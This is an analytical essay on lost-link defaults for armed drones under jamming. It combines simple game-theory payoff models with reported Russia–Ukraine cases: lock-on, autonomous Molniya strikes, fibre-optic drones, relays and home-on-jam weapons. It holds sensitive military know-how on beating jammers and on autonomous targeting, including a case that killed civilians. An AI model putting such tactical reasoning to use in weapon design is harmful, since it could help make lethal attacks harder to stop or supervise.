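A fail-safe default may also reduce the amount of jamming needed to stop an attack. Sharifi and colleagues note that continuous jamming across a wide band takes a lot of power, but modest interference can force commercial multicopters into their fail-safe modes. If the drone keeps flying home after its signal returns, as it does with some civilian autopilots, a short burst may be enough to end the attack. If the drone instead continues its attack when jammed, the defender would have to keep jamming until the last moment to prevent the operator from regaining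 control. Oktenli points out that intermittent interference can take fewer resources than continuous jamming and be harder to locate.

Mathematical work on jamming supports the idea that a jammer's operator may prefer to transmit only some of the time. *Controller-jammer game models of Denial of Service in control systems* (2017) analyses an attacker who disrupts the link between a controller and the equipment it runs. If the attacker benefits from staying quiet, for instance because the controller monitors the link for anything unusual, the attacker's best strategy can be to jam at random. A jammer's operator who fears an artillery strike has a similar reason to stay quiet, though the model isn't about weapons.

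Game-theory models of drone jamming usually concern whether the drone can keep its communications link. *Game Theory in defence applications* (2021), a review, describes one by Parras and colleagues in which a drone doesn't know exactly where the jammers are and manoeuvres to keep its link, which is its most important payoff. What an armed drone should do after losing the link is a separate question, and the answer affects whether the jammer gains anything by cutting it.

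### Secret and randomised defaults

In the model, keeping the default secret doesn't stop the defender from exploiting it when jamming costs 5, because the defender does better by jamming whether the drone returns or continues. The second step of the argument, that the defender knows the default, is therefore unnecessary when jamming is cheap. Knowing the default matters when jamming costs between 30 and 60, because the defender should then jam a drone that returns but not one that continues. It also matters for decoys, which are a waste of money against a drone that returns.

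It is also hard to keep a default secret in a long war. If half of a fleet were set to continue, the chance that the first ten jammed drones would all turn back would be about one in a thousand. An enemy that saw all ten turn back could therefore be fairly sure that most of the fleet would too. It could also examine the software of captured drones.

An attacker may instead want the enemy to believe that its drones will keep attacking when jammed, but this can be hard to prove. Scharre discusses a thought experiment by Horowitz in which the American ships blockading Cuba in 1962 were autonomous and programmed to fire on any Soviet ship that crossed the blockade line. This might have deterred the Soviet Union, but the United States could not have proved how it had programmed the ships without letting Soviet inspectors read the code. The threat is easier to believe in a long drone war, because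 the enemy can see what the drones do when it jams them.

A randomised default doesn't have to be kept secret. The designer sets a fixed share of drones to keep attacking when jammed and lets chance decide which ones. The enemy may learn the share but still can't predict what the next drone will do. Game theorists call this committing to a mixed strategy, and they call a game in which one side commits first and the other responds a Stackelberg game. *Analytical Stackelberg Resource Allocation in Sequential Attacker–Defender Games* (Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott, 2025) works out the best odds for a defender who has to protect several assets and an attacker who then responds. A randomised default reverses these roles, because the drone's designer commits first and the defender then decides whether to jam.

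Suppose again that jamming itself causes the defender a loss of 40. If a share x of the drones keep attacking when jammed, the defender's average loss is 40 + 30x if it jams and 60 if it doesn't. These are equal when x is two-thirds, so the designer can deter jamming by setting slightly more than two-thirds of the drones to keep attacking. The rest can return home, so accidental link failures lead to almost a third fewer unsupervised attacks than if every drone kept attacking.

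When jamming costs only 5, randomising doesn't help, because the defender jams even if every drone continues. A mixture then gives the attacker an average of the two defaults' results, which can't beat the better default alone. A randomised default would also be awkward to justify after a mistake, because the commander would have to explain that a random draw had made one drone attack without supervision when an identical drone beside it would have gone home.

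### What a returning drone is worth

In the model, a returned drone is worth only 2, roughly what an army might save by using a cheap drone again. But the drone may get another chance at the target. Suppose it can make one more attempt, with an even chance that the jammer will be off. Returning is then worth 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 2 = 31 on average, slightly more than the 30 from continuing, even if the attacker faces no penalty for wrong strikes.

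If the jammer is off only one time in ten, returning is worth 7.8, and the designer should have the drone continue as long as W is below 222. The choice therefore depends heavily on whether the defender can keep jamming. Repeated attempts wear the defender down somewhat. It loses 5 per attempt, so twelve attempts hurt it as much as one unjammed attack. But a convoy may have left before the drone can recharge, and a small drone may not have enough battery to get home.

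Reliability engineers have studied when a machine should abandon a mission, but mostly without considering an enemy who could exploit the rule for aborting. *Optimal Abort Policy for Mission-Critical Systems under Imperfect Condition Monitoring* (2025) weighs the chance of completing a mission against the risk of losing the machine, and includes combat among the uses of drones it covers. It also accounts for the time aborting takes. A failing drone might crash on the way home, so turning back may be pointless if the return journey is longer than the rest of the mission.

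*Minimizing expected losses in multi-component missions with task reduction and abort options* (Levitin and Xing, 2026) models a system whose parts can reduce their tasks as well as abort, and it treats hazards as random shocks. That suits lightning or stray radio interference, which will not become more frequent because a drone retreats from it, but an enemy will jam more often if jamming works. A rule that gives the best results against random shocks may therefore encourage an enemy to cause shocks deliberately. The jamming games include an opponent but leave out the decision to abort, so neither they nor these abort models cover an enemy who jams a drone to make it abort.

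### Does "uncertainty into permission" answer the objection?

Oktenli's first reply to the sanctuary objection is that the enemy is already attacking the weapon's sensors, navigation and communications. He argues that letting the weapon keep full authority when its evidence is degraded "does not defeat electronic attack" and only permits the weapon to act despite the uncertainty.

The model supports part of this. The defender jams whichever default the designer chooses, and jamming still halves the number of hits by a drone that continues. But Oktenli's reply doesn't remove the designer's advantage from continuing despite jamming. An attack worth 30 is much better for the designer than a returned drone worth 2, and jamming now saves the defender 25 instead of 55.

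His point about permission is mainly ethical. Less information about a target means weaker grounds for attacking it, and jamming doesn't strengthen them. This changes the designer's incentive only if the attacker gives enough weight to wrong strikes, which in the model means W above 280, or above about 27 if the enemy uses decoys. An army that gives them less weight still gains by accepting the uncertainty.

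The reply also fits some kinds of interference better than others. In Oktenli's example, the weapon loses its data link, its satellite navigation becomes unreliable, and smoke, decoys or electronic attack obscure what its sensors detect. If the enemy jams only the control link, the drone's camera works as well as before. If the drone then finishes the last 200 metres towards a tank its pilot has already picked, the pilot can no longer call off the attack, but little of the evidence for it has been lost. The evidence is much weaker when a drone dives through smoke at something shaped like a tank.

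Oktenli's second reply does address the incentive. He suggests that a weapon no longer allowed to attack should still be able to do other useful work, such as tracking the target or relaying data. If this raised the value of a drone that held its fire from 2 to 15, the limit on W would fall from 280 to 150.

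## What have Russia and Ukraine made their jammed drones do?

The war in Ukraine offers the most evidence of how armies respond when jamming threatens their drones. Russia and Ukraine mostly use onboard software to finish an attack that a pilot has begun. Long-range drones also follow planned routes to sites that people chose before launch, and a few drones have apparently picked targets by themselves. The evidence is weaker when the software makes more of the decision. Intercepted video shows a drone finishing an attack alone, but claims that a drone chose its own target rest mainly on wreckage and statements by officials and manufacturers.

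### Finishing an attack that a pilot started

A basic FPV drone misses its target or crashes when jamming cuts it off from its pilot. Jammers once protected only the most valuable equipment, but by late 2024 soldiers had them in trenches and on ordinary vehicles, according to *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, a Reuters story in The Christian Science Monitor. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that small Russian jammers typically cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres.

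Both armies' main answer to jamming is terminal guidance, which soldiers often call lock-on. The pilot flies the drone by hand until the target appears in the camera image, then marks it. The software finds the marked object in each new frame and steers the drone towards it. In a demonstration for CSIS by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, the pilot flipped a switch and a red square appeared around a moving truck. One algorithm then followed the truck while another flew the drone, and a neural network kept redrawing the truck's outline. Another widely used Ukrainian system still lets the pilot make small corrections while the link holds, but the drone carries on without the pilot if the link fails.

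Lock-on works against small jammers because the pilot can mark the target before the drone comes within their range. CSIS gives an average recognition range of about one kilometre in combat and up to two in good conditions. At 100 km/h, a drone would cross the last 300 metres in about eleven seconds without needing a command. To stop the pilot from marking the target, the defender has to break the link further out. If the operator's signal stays about as strong, a jammer that can only just break the link at 200 to 300 metres needs 11 to 25 times the power to break it at one kilometre.

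The link can fail without jamming. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment and a former drone operator, gives the example of the Hornet, an American-made strike drone that Ukrainian crews control through Starlink satellites. Its signal can drop out during sharp manoeuvres or a steep dive, presumably because the antenna no longer faces the satellites. Lock-on lets the drone complete the attack. He says that a large share of modern Ukrainian drones have lock-on, and that the operator still makes the final choice of target. His account appears in 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on a Business Insider article.

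Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a video feed that Russian forces intercepted from a Ukrainian drone, in which the drone locks on and continues after losing its signal. The video is direct evidence that a drone can do this, but one video can't show how often it succeeds.

A pilot with the call sign Mex described a strike 20 kilometres away on what appeared to be a Russian tank in *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (Pavlov and Hunder, Reuters, 2025). "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it," he said. He also said the system has learned to recognise objects such as cars and motorcycles. If he places his mark while the car is apparently still two or three kilometres away, the system adjusts to the car. This makes the pilot's job easier but also gives the software a small part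 in choosing the target. If two vehicles are close together, the adjustment might determine which one the drone hits.

Russia uses lock-on too. Its Lancet loitering munition had early problems with it but was using it in about a third of attacks by March 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025), summarizing an article by the technology writer David Hambling. That October, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronic-warfare specialist known as "Flash", identified automatic lock-on in intercepted footage from the Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing strike drone (Kohanets, *Russian Molniya Drones Add Machine-Vision Tracking, Boosting Range and Overcoming Signal Loss*).

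### How often do guided drones hit?

Estimates of the benefit are large, but none comes from a controlled comparison. Reuters quoted a Ukrainian official in 2024, CSIS interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officers, officials and manufacturers, and Hambling compared developers' claims with the experience of "Michael", the commander of Typhoon, a National Guard drone unit.

| Source of the estimate | Without guidance | With guidance | Basis |
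|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian official, July 2024 | 30–50% for most FPV units, as low as 10% for new pilots | Around 80% | Official's statement for unguided drones, forecast for guided ones |
| CSIS | About 10–20%; highly skilled pilots 30–50% | About 70–80% | Interviews |
| Developers, March 2025 | No figure | 80% | Manufacturers' claim |
| Typhoon's commander, March 2025 | About 80% for a skilled pilot with good equipment | Inconclusive | Experience and "a couple of" tests |

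The 80% figure was a forecast before developers claimed to have reached it, so the later estimates may not be independent of the earlier one. CSIS also reports that a target now often takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. This fits its hit rates, since a target takes eight drones on average if one in eight hits, but it may be the same estimate in another form. CSIS describes the improvement as three- to fourfold, which is correct if unguided drones hit 20% of the time, but it would be seven- or eightfold if they hit 10% of the time.

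CSIS says Ukrainian forces expect a guided drone to strike within a "reasonable radius", so it will probably hit the tank but not necessarily a weak point. A good pilot might hit less often but destroy more tanks per hit.

Jamming also makes the results hard to check because it can cut off the drone's video. By late 2024 the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics had sold more than 15,000 units of its targeting software and delivered over 10,000. Its chief operating officer, Dmytro Vovchuk, told Reuters that drones using it had "definitely" destroyed three tanks, along with many logistics targets, but that electronic warfare around valuable targets often prevented visual confirmation. A hit rate based on confirmed strikes may therefore leave out many of the attacks made under jamming, where the software matters most.

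Michael's own test results were less favourable. The system locked on only when the target stood out clearly from its background, and locking on was especially difficult in summer. His claim that a skilled pilot can also reach 80% is hard to reconcile with Hambling's report that jamming brings down at least half of FPVs before they arrive. If that applied to his unit, no pilot could exceed 50%. He may have meant flights with better radios or less jamming, in which case guidance would help less.

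These sources describe the war only up to early 2025. Zhluktenko's account from August 2026 shows that lock-on has become common but gives no hit rate. The best estimate is still that guidance helps an average pilot greatly and an excellent one much less. If guided drones still hit at anything close to the earlier rates, making them turn back when jammed would forfeit many hits.

### Following a planned route

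Some drones don't need a link for most of the flight because people choose the route and destination beforehand. Ukraine's long-range attack drones have to cross a strip of Russian electronic warfare about 60 km wide along the border. According to an industry representative interviewed by CSIS, some of them follow the route without satellite navigation by comparing camera images with stored satellite and terrain data. The route usually has more than 1,000 waypoints, which take the drone around air defences. Ukrainian officials declined to discuss the technology.

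Such a drone can still depend on a person at the end of its flight. By one account, the Lyutyi carried out up to 80% of Ukraine's successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. CSIS reports that it flies parts of its route by itself, but that operators mainly fly the final approach by hand. One operator described a target more than 1,250 km away. Officials would not explain how operators keep in contact with the drone at that distance.

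Russia has adopted similar navigation for the Geran, its version of the Shahed. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reported in October 2026 that these drones can navigate using stored images of the terrain. They therefore depend less on satellite signals, but the crew still chooses the target before launch.

A simpler technique is to hold a steady course through the jamming. One Ukrainian guidance system, the VGI-9, has what its makers call cruise control. When interference begins, the pilot switches it on, and the drone keeps its height, speed and direction until it is past the interference and the pilot can take over again. This is a fail-operational technique, although CSIS calls it a fail-safe because it prevents a crash. The pilot still decides whether to attack, so an army can keep its drones flying forward through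 jamming without letting them strike on their own.

The most famous case of drones flying on after losing their signal is Operation Spiderweb. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked aircraft at Russian air bases with drones hidden in lorries and driven close to their targets. According to the Ukrainian account relayed by 24 Канал, drones that lost their signal continued along a programmed route and automatically struck their assigned targets.

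Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* gives the software a larger role, reporting that the drones used AI to "find and strike" their targets after losing the signal. The two accounts may describe the same behaviour, since a drone following a planned route to a parked aircraft could arrive a few metres off and still have to recognise the aircraft to hit it. The difference would matter if the aircraft had been moved, because a drone that only followed its route would hit empty concrete, while one that searched might choose another aircraft.

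Both versions come from the side that carried out the attack, and both describe a lost signal, not specifically jamming. A drone that has lost its video link also can't show its operator what it does next. Russia's reaction offers some indirect evidence. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War says that after the operation Russian crews put tyres and different coats of paint on their aircraft, which could make it harder for software to match them with stored images. This suggests that Russia took image recognition seriously, but it doesn't show that every drone in the attack used it.

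### Searching for a target

The best-documented evidence that a drone in this war has picked its own target comes from the Molniya, a plywood aircraft with a declared range of up to 40 km. An operator flies the standard version by radio. In mid-2026, however, a Molniya with no visible control antenna struck a Ukrainian facility. It carried only a camera and a computer, according to TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin*. Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, thought its navigation, search and attack might soon be fully autonomous.

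On 3 July he wrote that Russia had begun using an autonomous version "en masse" around the city of Zaporizhzhia (Levytska, 2026, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*). "A UAV detector no longer saves you," he warned. Detectors pick up a drone's radio signals, and this version sends none.

Three days later a Molniya killed three civilians near a petrol station in the city, including Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. The drone was flying to the station when it hit a wall and exploded. The New York Times investigation *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reports that Ukrainian commanders and forensic experts concluded that people had programmed the drone to fly to that station, and that its software then chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks. The evidence for this, listed in Meduza's *NYT*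 (2026), varies in strength.

| Recovered or observed | What investigators inferred | How far it supports the inference |
|---|---|---|
| No control antenna, and no radio signals from a group of about six drones | No pilot was flying them | Strongly |
| A camera and an Nvidia minicomputer | The computer made the targeting decision | Weakly, since the piloted Lancet also uses Nvidia processors for targeting |
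| Terrain images stored in the computer | The drone navigated by landmarks | Strongly, but a drone on a planned route would carry them too |
| Code that, according to Ukrainian officials, shows which types of target the drone had learned to attack | The drone picked an object of one of those types | Strongly, if the officials read the code correctly |

New York Times reporters photographed the minicomputers in two other drones from the same campaign, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. As Meduza points out, the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people doesn't appear in the article. The hit on the wall also doesn't show what the drone was aiming at. The evidence that the drone had no pilot is therefore very good, and the evidence that it selected its own target is good but depends heavily on the Ukrainian interpretation of the code.

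If that reading is right, people picked the petrol station and the drone's software picked only what to hit there. That gave the drone much less freedom than one that searches a whole district for anything that looks like a truck, but more than one that follows a mark a pilot placed on a particular tank. Nobody could have called off the attack after launch.

Like the basic Shahed, this Molniya has no control link to jam and therefore no lost-link default. Ukrainian crews brought one down with interceptor drones in early July, the first confirmed interception of the autonomous version, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026). Beskrestnov said it contained a separate circuit that would blow it up if anyone opened the top cover. The Russians apparently wanted to keep its workings secret, but Ukraine recovered others intact.

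Another Russian drone, the V2U, may have reached this stage earlier. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* says Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system in combat. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2Us found a computer powerful enough to run recognition software but no components for operator control. The study also cites battlefield behaviour, including independent target selection and group flight in which the drones appeared to coordinate by visual markings. CSIS may have written "likely" because observers can see a group strike something but cannot easily tell whether the software chose the target in flight or a person chose it before launch.

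The drone manufacturer Alexander Kokhanovskyy says that in a trial near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024, ten Ukrainian drones cut their own communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers. The drones sent back no video. Kyiv has not confirmed his account, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), which calls the attack potentially the first publicly reported use of such weapons against people, although a UN panel had earlier described a similar use of the Turkish Kargu-2 in Libya. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying of one drone, "Everything it sees will be killed," and reports that his company has not repeated the trial.

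Shortly after losing his job as Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov confirmed a later test. He told Kramer (2026), in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, that Ukraine had carried out strikes on occupied Crimea with a drone that chooses targets without a radio connection to a pilot. He said the drone was not in mass production.

### A drone that can choose but usually doesn't

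Some drones fall between lock-on and these trials because their software can select a target, although the crew normally does. Ukraine uses them against trucks, fuel tankers and trains far behind the front. In June 2026 the defence ministry explained that an operator flies the drone to a designated area, where the onboard system takes over. The system navigates by the terrain, recognises military equipment and places a tracking marker on a valid target, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026). On this description, the software chooses a vehicle within the area the operator has chosen.

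In *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* (Altman, 2026), an officer of the Azov corps, whose units helped to develop these attacks, says the software can recognise and engage a target without the operator, and that "if necessary" the whole process can run that way. But he says his unit's policy is that only the operator decides to strike.

Accounts differ on whether the Hornet, one of the drones his unit flies, can choose its own target. Zhluktenko says that its operator selects the target before lock-on takes over. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War says in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* that it can select a truck or armoured vehicle by itself "even without a connection to the pilot", though he adds that the precise role of AI is unclear. On both accounts,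 the drone can continue its attack if the link fails after the operator has picked a target. If the link fails before then, the drone should not attack under Azov's policy, but on Barros's account it could. The difference might be only a setting, which an enemy couldn't determine by looking at the outside of the drone.

### How far does jamming explain the change?

Developers and soldiers often give jamming as a reason for onboard guidance. Vovchuk said that his company's software allowed strikes on targets which were protected by jammers and which "it was not cost-effective to hit" before. The official who spoke to Reuters in 2024 called jamming the main reason for falling hit rates. Ukrainian jammers also frequently disrupted Ukrainian drones, Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, then commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, said, according to CSIS's study of Ukraine.

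The Ukrainians complain that jammed drones crash or miss. They don't describe Russians exploiting a drone's tendency to fly home. Their experience is therefore good evidence that jamming creates demand for software that can finish an attack, but it provides little evidence about whether a predictable retreat adds to that demand.

Hit rates also depend heavily on the pilot. In 2024 most FPV units hit 30–50% of the time and new pilots as little as 10%. If both groups faced similar jamming, the gap of 20 to 40 percentage points came mostly from skill. Guidance removes part of that gap even where nobody is jamming. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use autonomous features in half an hour to a day.

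Ordinary radio problems cause some of the remaining failures. Terrain can block the link when the drone descends below the radio horizon. Relay drones can help, but crews don't always have one. CSIS also reports signal delays of two to three seconds. A car travelling at 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 metres in that time, so the pilot is aiming at where the car used to be. Lock-on solves both problems because the camera, computer and controls are all on the drone.

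The pilot shortage that Goncharuk described is another reason. Mykyta Rozhkov of the Ukrainian company Frontline Robotics says that autonomy lets one operator control more drones at once, according to 24 Канал. "Walrus", who develops drones for the National Guard, made the same point to Euromaidan Press. Russia has also set up a unit called Rubicon to hunt pilots, and Fedorov wanted operators to be able to work from any city in Ukraine, with autonomy as the next stage, as RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield* reports. Pilots can more easily stay far from the front if their drones don't need a continuous link.

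The Azov officer gives jamming the smallest role, estimating that electronic warfare makes up only about 10% of Russia's effort to stop drones, alongside nets, interceptors, observation posts and soldiers with shotguns. He values AI at least as much for navigation and identifying targets as for resisting jamming. His figure is for attacks deep behind the lines, where Russia has far more ground to protect, and shouldn't be applied to the front. There, heavy jamming has also led many units to choose a different solution, drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. These now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026).

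Jamming is probably the main reason why FPV drones near the front now finish their attacks without a pilot's control. Terrain and signal delay would also be reasons to install the same equipment, but on fewer drones. Jamming explains less about why some drones choose their own targets, because lock-on already gets a drone through the last jammed stretch and stored maps get it through the rest. Target selection lets a drone attack something that nobody has marked, without a pilot and without a signal that might warn the people below. The Molniya has no antenna, which protects it from detectors as well as from jammers.

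Many of the people who build and fly these drones don't want full autonomy, at least not yet. The Norwegian engineering journalist Valle (2026) writes in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* that it may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily. The Azov officer doesn't want to "over rely" on AI. Others told Euromaidan Press that Ukrainians, and even Russians, were wary of misidentifications that could make a drone attack its own side. "Jack", an AI programmer with the National Guard, said that systems that search, identify, decide and strike without supervision were still extremely difficult to make reliable at scale.

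Walrus disagreed about how long this restraint would last. He said both sides already had the capability but didn't use it widely, and he expected adoption to increase within 18 months. For now, the strongest practical argument against using it is that people are better at finding targets. An officer of the Unmanned Systems Forces said that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots had spotted, even though the developers had trained the software on plenty of footage of Russian tanks. He, too, thought wider adoption was "just a matter of time".

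## Can a drone resist jamming with a person still in control?

The incentive to hand an attack to software weakens if the enemy can't easily cut the control link, because the drone then seldom needs its lost-link default. An army can protect the link by using fibre-optic cable, making its radio links harder to jam, or attacking the jammers.

### How a fibre-optic drone works

An optical fibre is a strand of glass or plastic about as wide as a human hair. The pilot's commands travel along it as pulses of light, and the camera's picture comes back the same way. A converter at each end changes electrical signals into light and back. The drone carries the spool, so the fibre unwinds behind it and lies still on the ground. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), the spool and converter replace the radio modules and antennas.

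A jammer overwhelms a radio receiver, but a fibre-optic control link carries its signal as light and has no radio receiver. The pilot's picture stays sharp even when the drone is behind a hill or inside a building, where a radio signal would fade. Like the pilotless Molniya, the drone sends no radio signal, so it also escapes many detection systems, as the U.S. Army's *Fiber Optic Drones* points out. Jamming its satellite navigation won't stop it while the pilot can see where it's going.

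A fibre-optic drone still needs a lost-link default because cables break, but an enemy usually can't break one from a distance at will. In the earlier model, a drone that turns back after losing its link loses at most 28 points of value. If a jammer cuts the link on every flight, the average loss per attack is also at most 28. If the cable breaks on one flight in ten, the average is at most 2.8, which an army might well accept to avoid unsupervised attacks.

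### Range and numbers

Russia began flying fiber-optic drones in spring 2024, according to *Inside Ukraine's Fiber-Optic Drone War* (Altman, 2025). They appeared at scale that August, after Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region (Sutea, 2026, *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*).

Their range has grown quickly. In May 2025 "Yas", who commands the Azov brigade's drone battalion, told Altman that his unit had used cables of up to 15 km and that the Russians already had 30 km cables. Ukrainska Pravda reported that by January 2026 most Ukrainian units were working at 15 to 25 km and a few teams at 40 to 50 km. Serhii Lavrentiev, a Ukrainian drone operator in the Kharkiv region, said in May 2026 that Russian spools there had grown from 20 or 30 km to 50 km within a year, according to Gwara Media's *Russians expand area for using fiber optic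 drones in Kharkiv Oblast* (2026).

A drone controlled by cable doesn't necessarily have a shorter range than one controlled by radio. Yas said the radio drones his unit got from the state usually couldn't work more than five to eight kilometres from the line of contact.

Estimates of how many drones use fibre vary enormously. The table includes figures from StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026), which doesn't explain where they come from.

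| Date | Drones covered | Share using fibre | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Azov's drone battalion | Under 5% | Altman |
| January 2026 | All drones along the whole front | At most 15% | Ukrainska Pravda |
| April 2026 | Ukrainian and Russian drones | 32% and 24% | StrategyPage |
| May 2026 | Russian attack drones in one part of the Kharkiv region | 90% | Gwara Media |
| September 2026 | Ukraine's National Guard | 70%, up from about a fifth | Vivdych |

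These numbers don't form a single trend. A count of all drones presumably includes reconnaissance quadcopters, which rarely need a cable, and units differ in what equipment they can get. StrategyPage's figures also show Ukraine ahead, although Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, had said in January that his forces were only "catching up" in fibre-optic drones.

The supply of fibre-optic drones has risen. By 21 April 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry had delivered 92% as many as in all of 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). That is about three times 2025's average pace.

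### What the cable costs

The spool of fibre weighs more than a kilogram, and a longer cable needs a bigger spool. The weight leaves less capacity for the warhead and battery, and makes the drone slower and clumsier. When Russia was testing fibre on the Molniya, Beskrestnov expected the cable to reduce the drone's warhead and range, the Institute for the Study of War reported in October 2025.

Accounts differ on how often cables snag. The US Army page says tangling and weight have limited these drones less than people expected. DW's *Fiber-optic drones new twist to Russia's war in Ukraine* (2025) lists snagging among their weaknesses, and Yas said careless handling could tear the fibre. Some faults arise during manufacturing. A spool manufacturer told Ukrainska Pravda that a kink or uneven winding ruins the whole spool, and most Ukrainian winding machines are homemade. One crew's vehicle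 made three or four runs under fire to deliver drones that turned out to be defective.

Yas put the chance of success at about 50% for a fully working fibre-optic drone and as low as 30% for a radio drone. The comparison is loose because the 50% excludes defective drones, and he first gave it as the chance of striking the target and later as the chance of reaching it. The 50% is also lower than the 70–80% that CSIS's interviewees claimed for terminal guidance, so an army that believed both figures would still want terminal-guidance software.

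A drone with 10 km of fibre-optic cable cost about $1,200 in May 2025. The price of Chinese fibre then rose from $2.33 a kilometre in 2025 to $5.83 in 2026, according to 404 Media's *War and Data Centers Are Driving Up the Cost of Fiber Optic*. That raised the cost of fibre for a 20 km spool from about $47 to $117, still a small part of the drone's cost. But Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers trigger fiber optic cable shortage, squeezing Ukrainian drone operations* reports that one Ukrainian company faced a tenfold increase, which would be about $470 a spool if it started from the 2025 price.

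The availability of optical fibre may be a bigger problem than its price. Russia and Ukraine together use 50 to 60 million kilometres a year, enough for roughly 2.5 to 3 million spools of 20 km, and most of it comes from China. Ukraine makes no optical fibre, and its drones destroyed Russia's only fibre factory in spring 2025. Both armies therefore depend on a supplier they don't control for jam-proof links to their drones.

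The cable can also lead an enemy to the pilot. In February 2025 a Ukrainian team from the Kara Dag Brigade tracked down a Russian drone crew by following fibres across the snow, Euromaidan Press reports. Tracing a single strand has since become harder, because hundreds of old ones cover the most heavily fought-over fields. A soldier quoted in CEPA's *A New and More Deadly Drone on Russia’s Battlefields* says that cables also sometimes wind around vehicles' wheels and stop them.

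### Sturdier radio links

Frequency hopping works less well once the enemy has learned which bands to cover. Yas described a continual race in which the Russians find a way to jam a control channel and quickly share the method with other units, the Ukrainians move to other frequencies, and the Russians follow. The same happened with video. Free channels are also scarce, because so many Ukrainian drones are in the air that units have to coordinate to avoid overloading a frequency. A radio that hops across more of the spectrum will run into more friendly traffic.

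Directional antennas help more with the commands sent to a drone than with the video it sends back. When a drone flies towards a jammer, its operator is behind it, so an antenna on the drone that favours signals from behind can reject much of the noise. But from the ground station, the drone and a jammer beside its target lie in almost the same direction, so an antenna that picks up more of the video signal also picks up more of the noise.

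A relay drone receives the operator's signal and sends it on, replacing one long link with two shorter ones. It can also carry the signal over a ridge. Azov's crew landed a relay on the roof of a building for one attack and flew a second drone inside, where the picture was "just perfect".

The earlier radio example, with a jammer 0.5 km from the drone and 10.5 km from the operator, shows how much relays can help. If relays of equal power divide the route as favourably as possible into n hops, the jammer's advantage on each hop is

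((operator–jammer distance ÷ drone–jammer distance)^(1/n) − 1)²

One relay splits the link into two hops and cuts the jammer's advantage from 400 to about 13. Two relays cut it to 3.1 and three to 1.3. With four, the friendly signal is stronger than the jammer's on every hop.

That applies in open space and against a single jammer. The last of the four relays would also have to fly within a kilometre of the jammer, where soldiers can shoot it down. Once the drone is 100 metres from the jammer, the noise is again more than twice as strong as the signal, even if all four relays have moved up behind the drone. So even four relays may not keep the pilot in control for the last few seconds.

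In a mesh network, every drone can act as a relay for the others, and messages take another route if one drone drops out. The drone nearest the target benefits less than the network as a whole, because it may have no neighbour close enough for their signals to get through the jamming. Each relay also has to retransmit the video, which uses up capacity and adds delay on a shared channel.

### Attacking the jammer

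A jammer has to transmit, and a weapon can follow its signal. Some air-to-air missiles, including the American AMRAAM, have a home-on-jam mode. Noise from the target aircraft can prevent the missile's radar from measuring the distance, but the missile can still find the direction of the noise and steer towards it. Ground forces use the same idea against radars. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition, circles an area until it detects a radar, then dives on it.

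The method has spread to weapons for Ukraine. In 2024 the US Air Force ordered seekers that let winged bombs home in on satellite-navigation jammers. These bombs don't restore a drone's jammed control link, but they threaten the people who operate jammers.

The threat of losing a jammer to a homing weapon can deter jamming even if the drones go home when jammed. In the earlier model, jamming such a drone stops being worthwhile once it costs the defender more than 60. Suppose a jammer and its crew are worth 200 and each use carries a 0.3 chance of losing them. The expected loss of 60, added to the basic cost of 5, brings the total to 65, so the defender does better to leave the jammer off, and the drone's pilot stays in control. If the defender instead switches the jammer off whenever a homing weapon approaches, the pilot can control the drone for a while.

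Targeting the jammer works much less well when the jammer is cheap. If it is a box worth 20 sitting in a trench, even certain destruction raises the cost of jamming only to 25. The defender can also place the box well away from the crew, set up decoy transmitters, or use one jammer against so many drones that stopping them is worth losing it.

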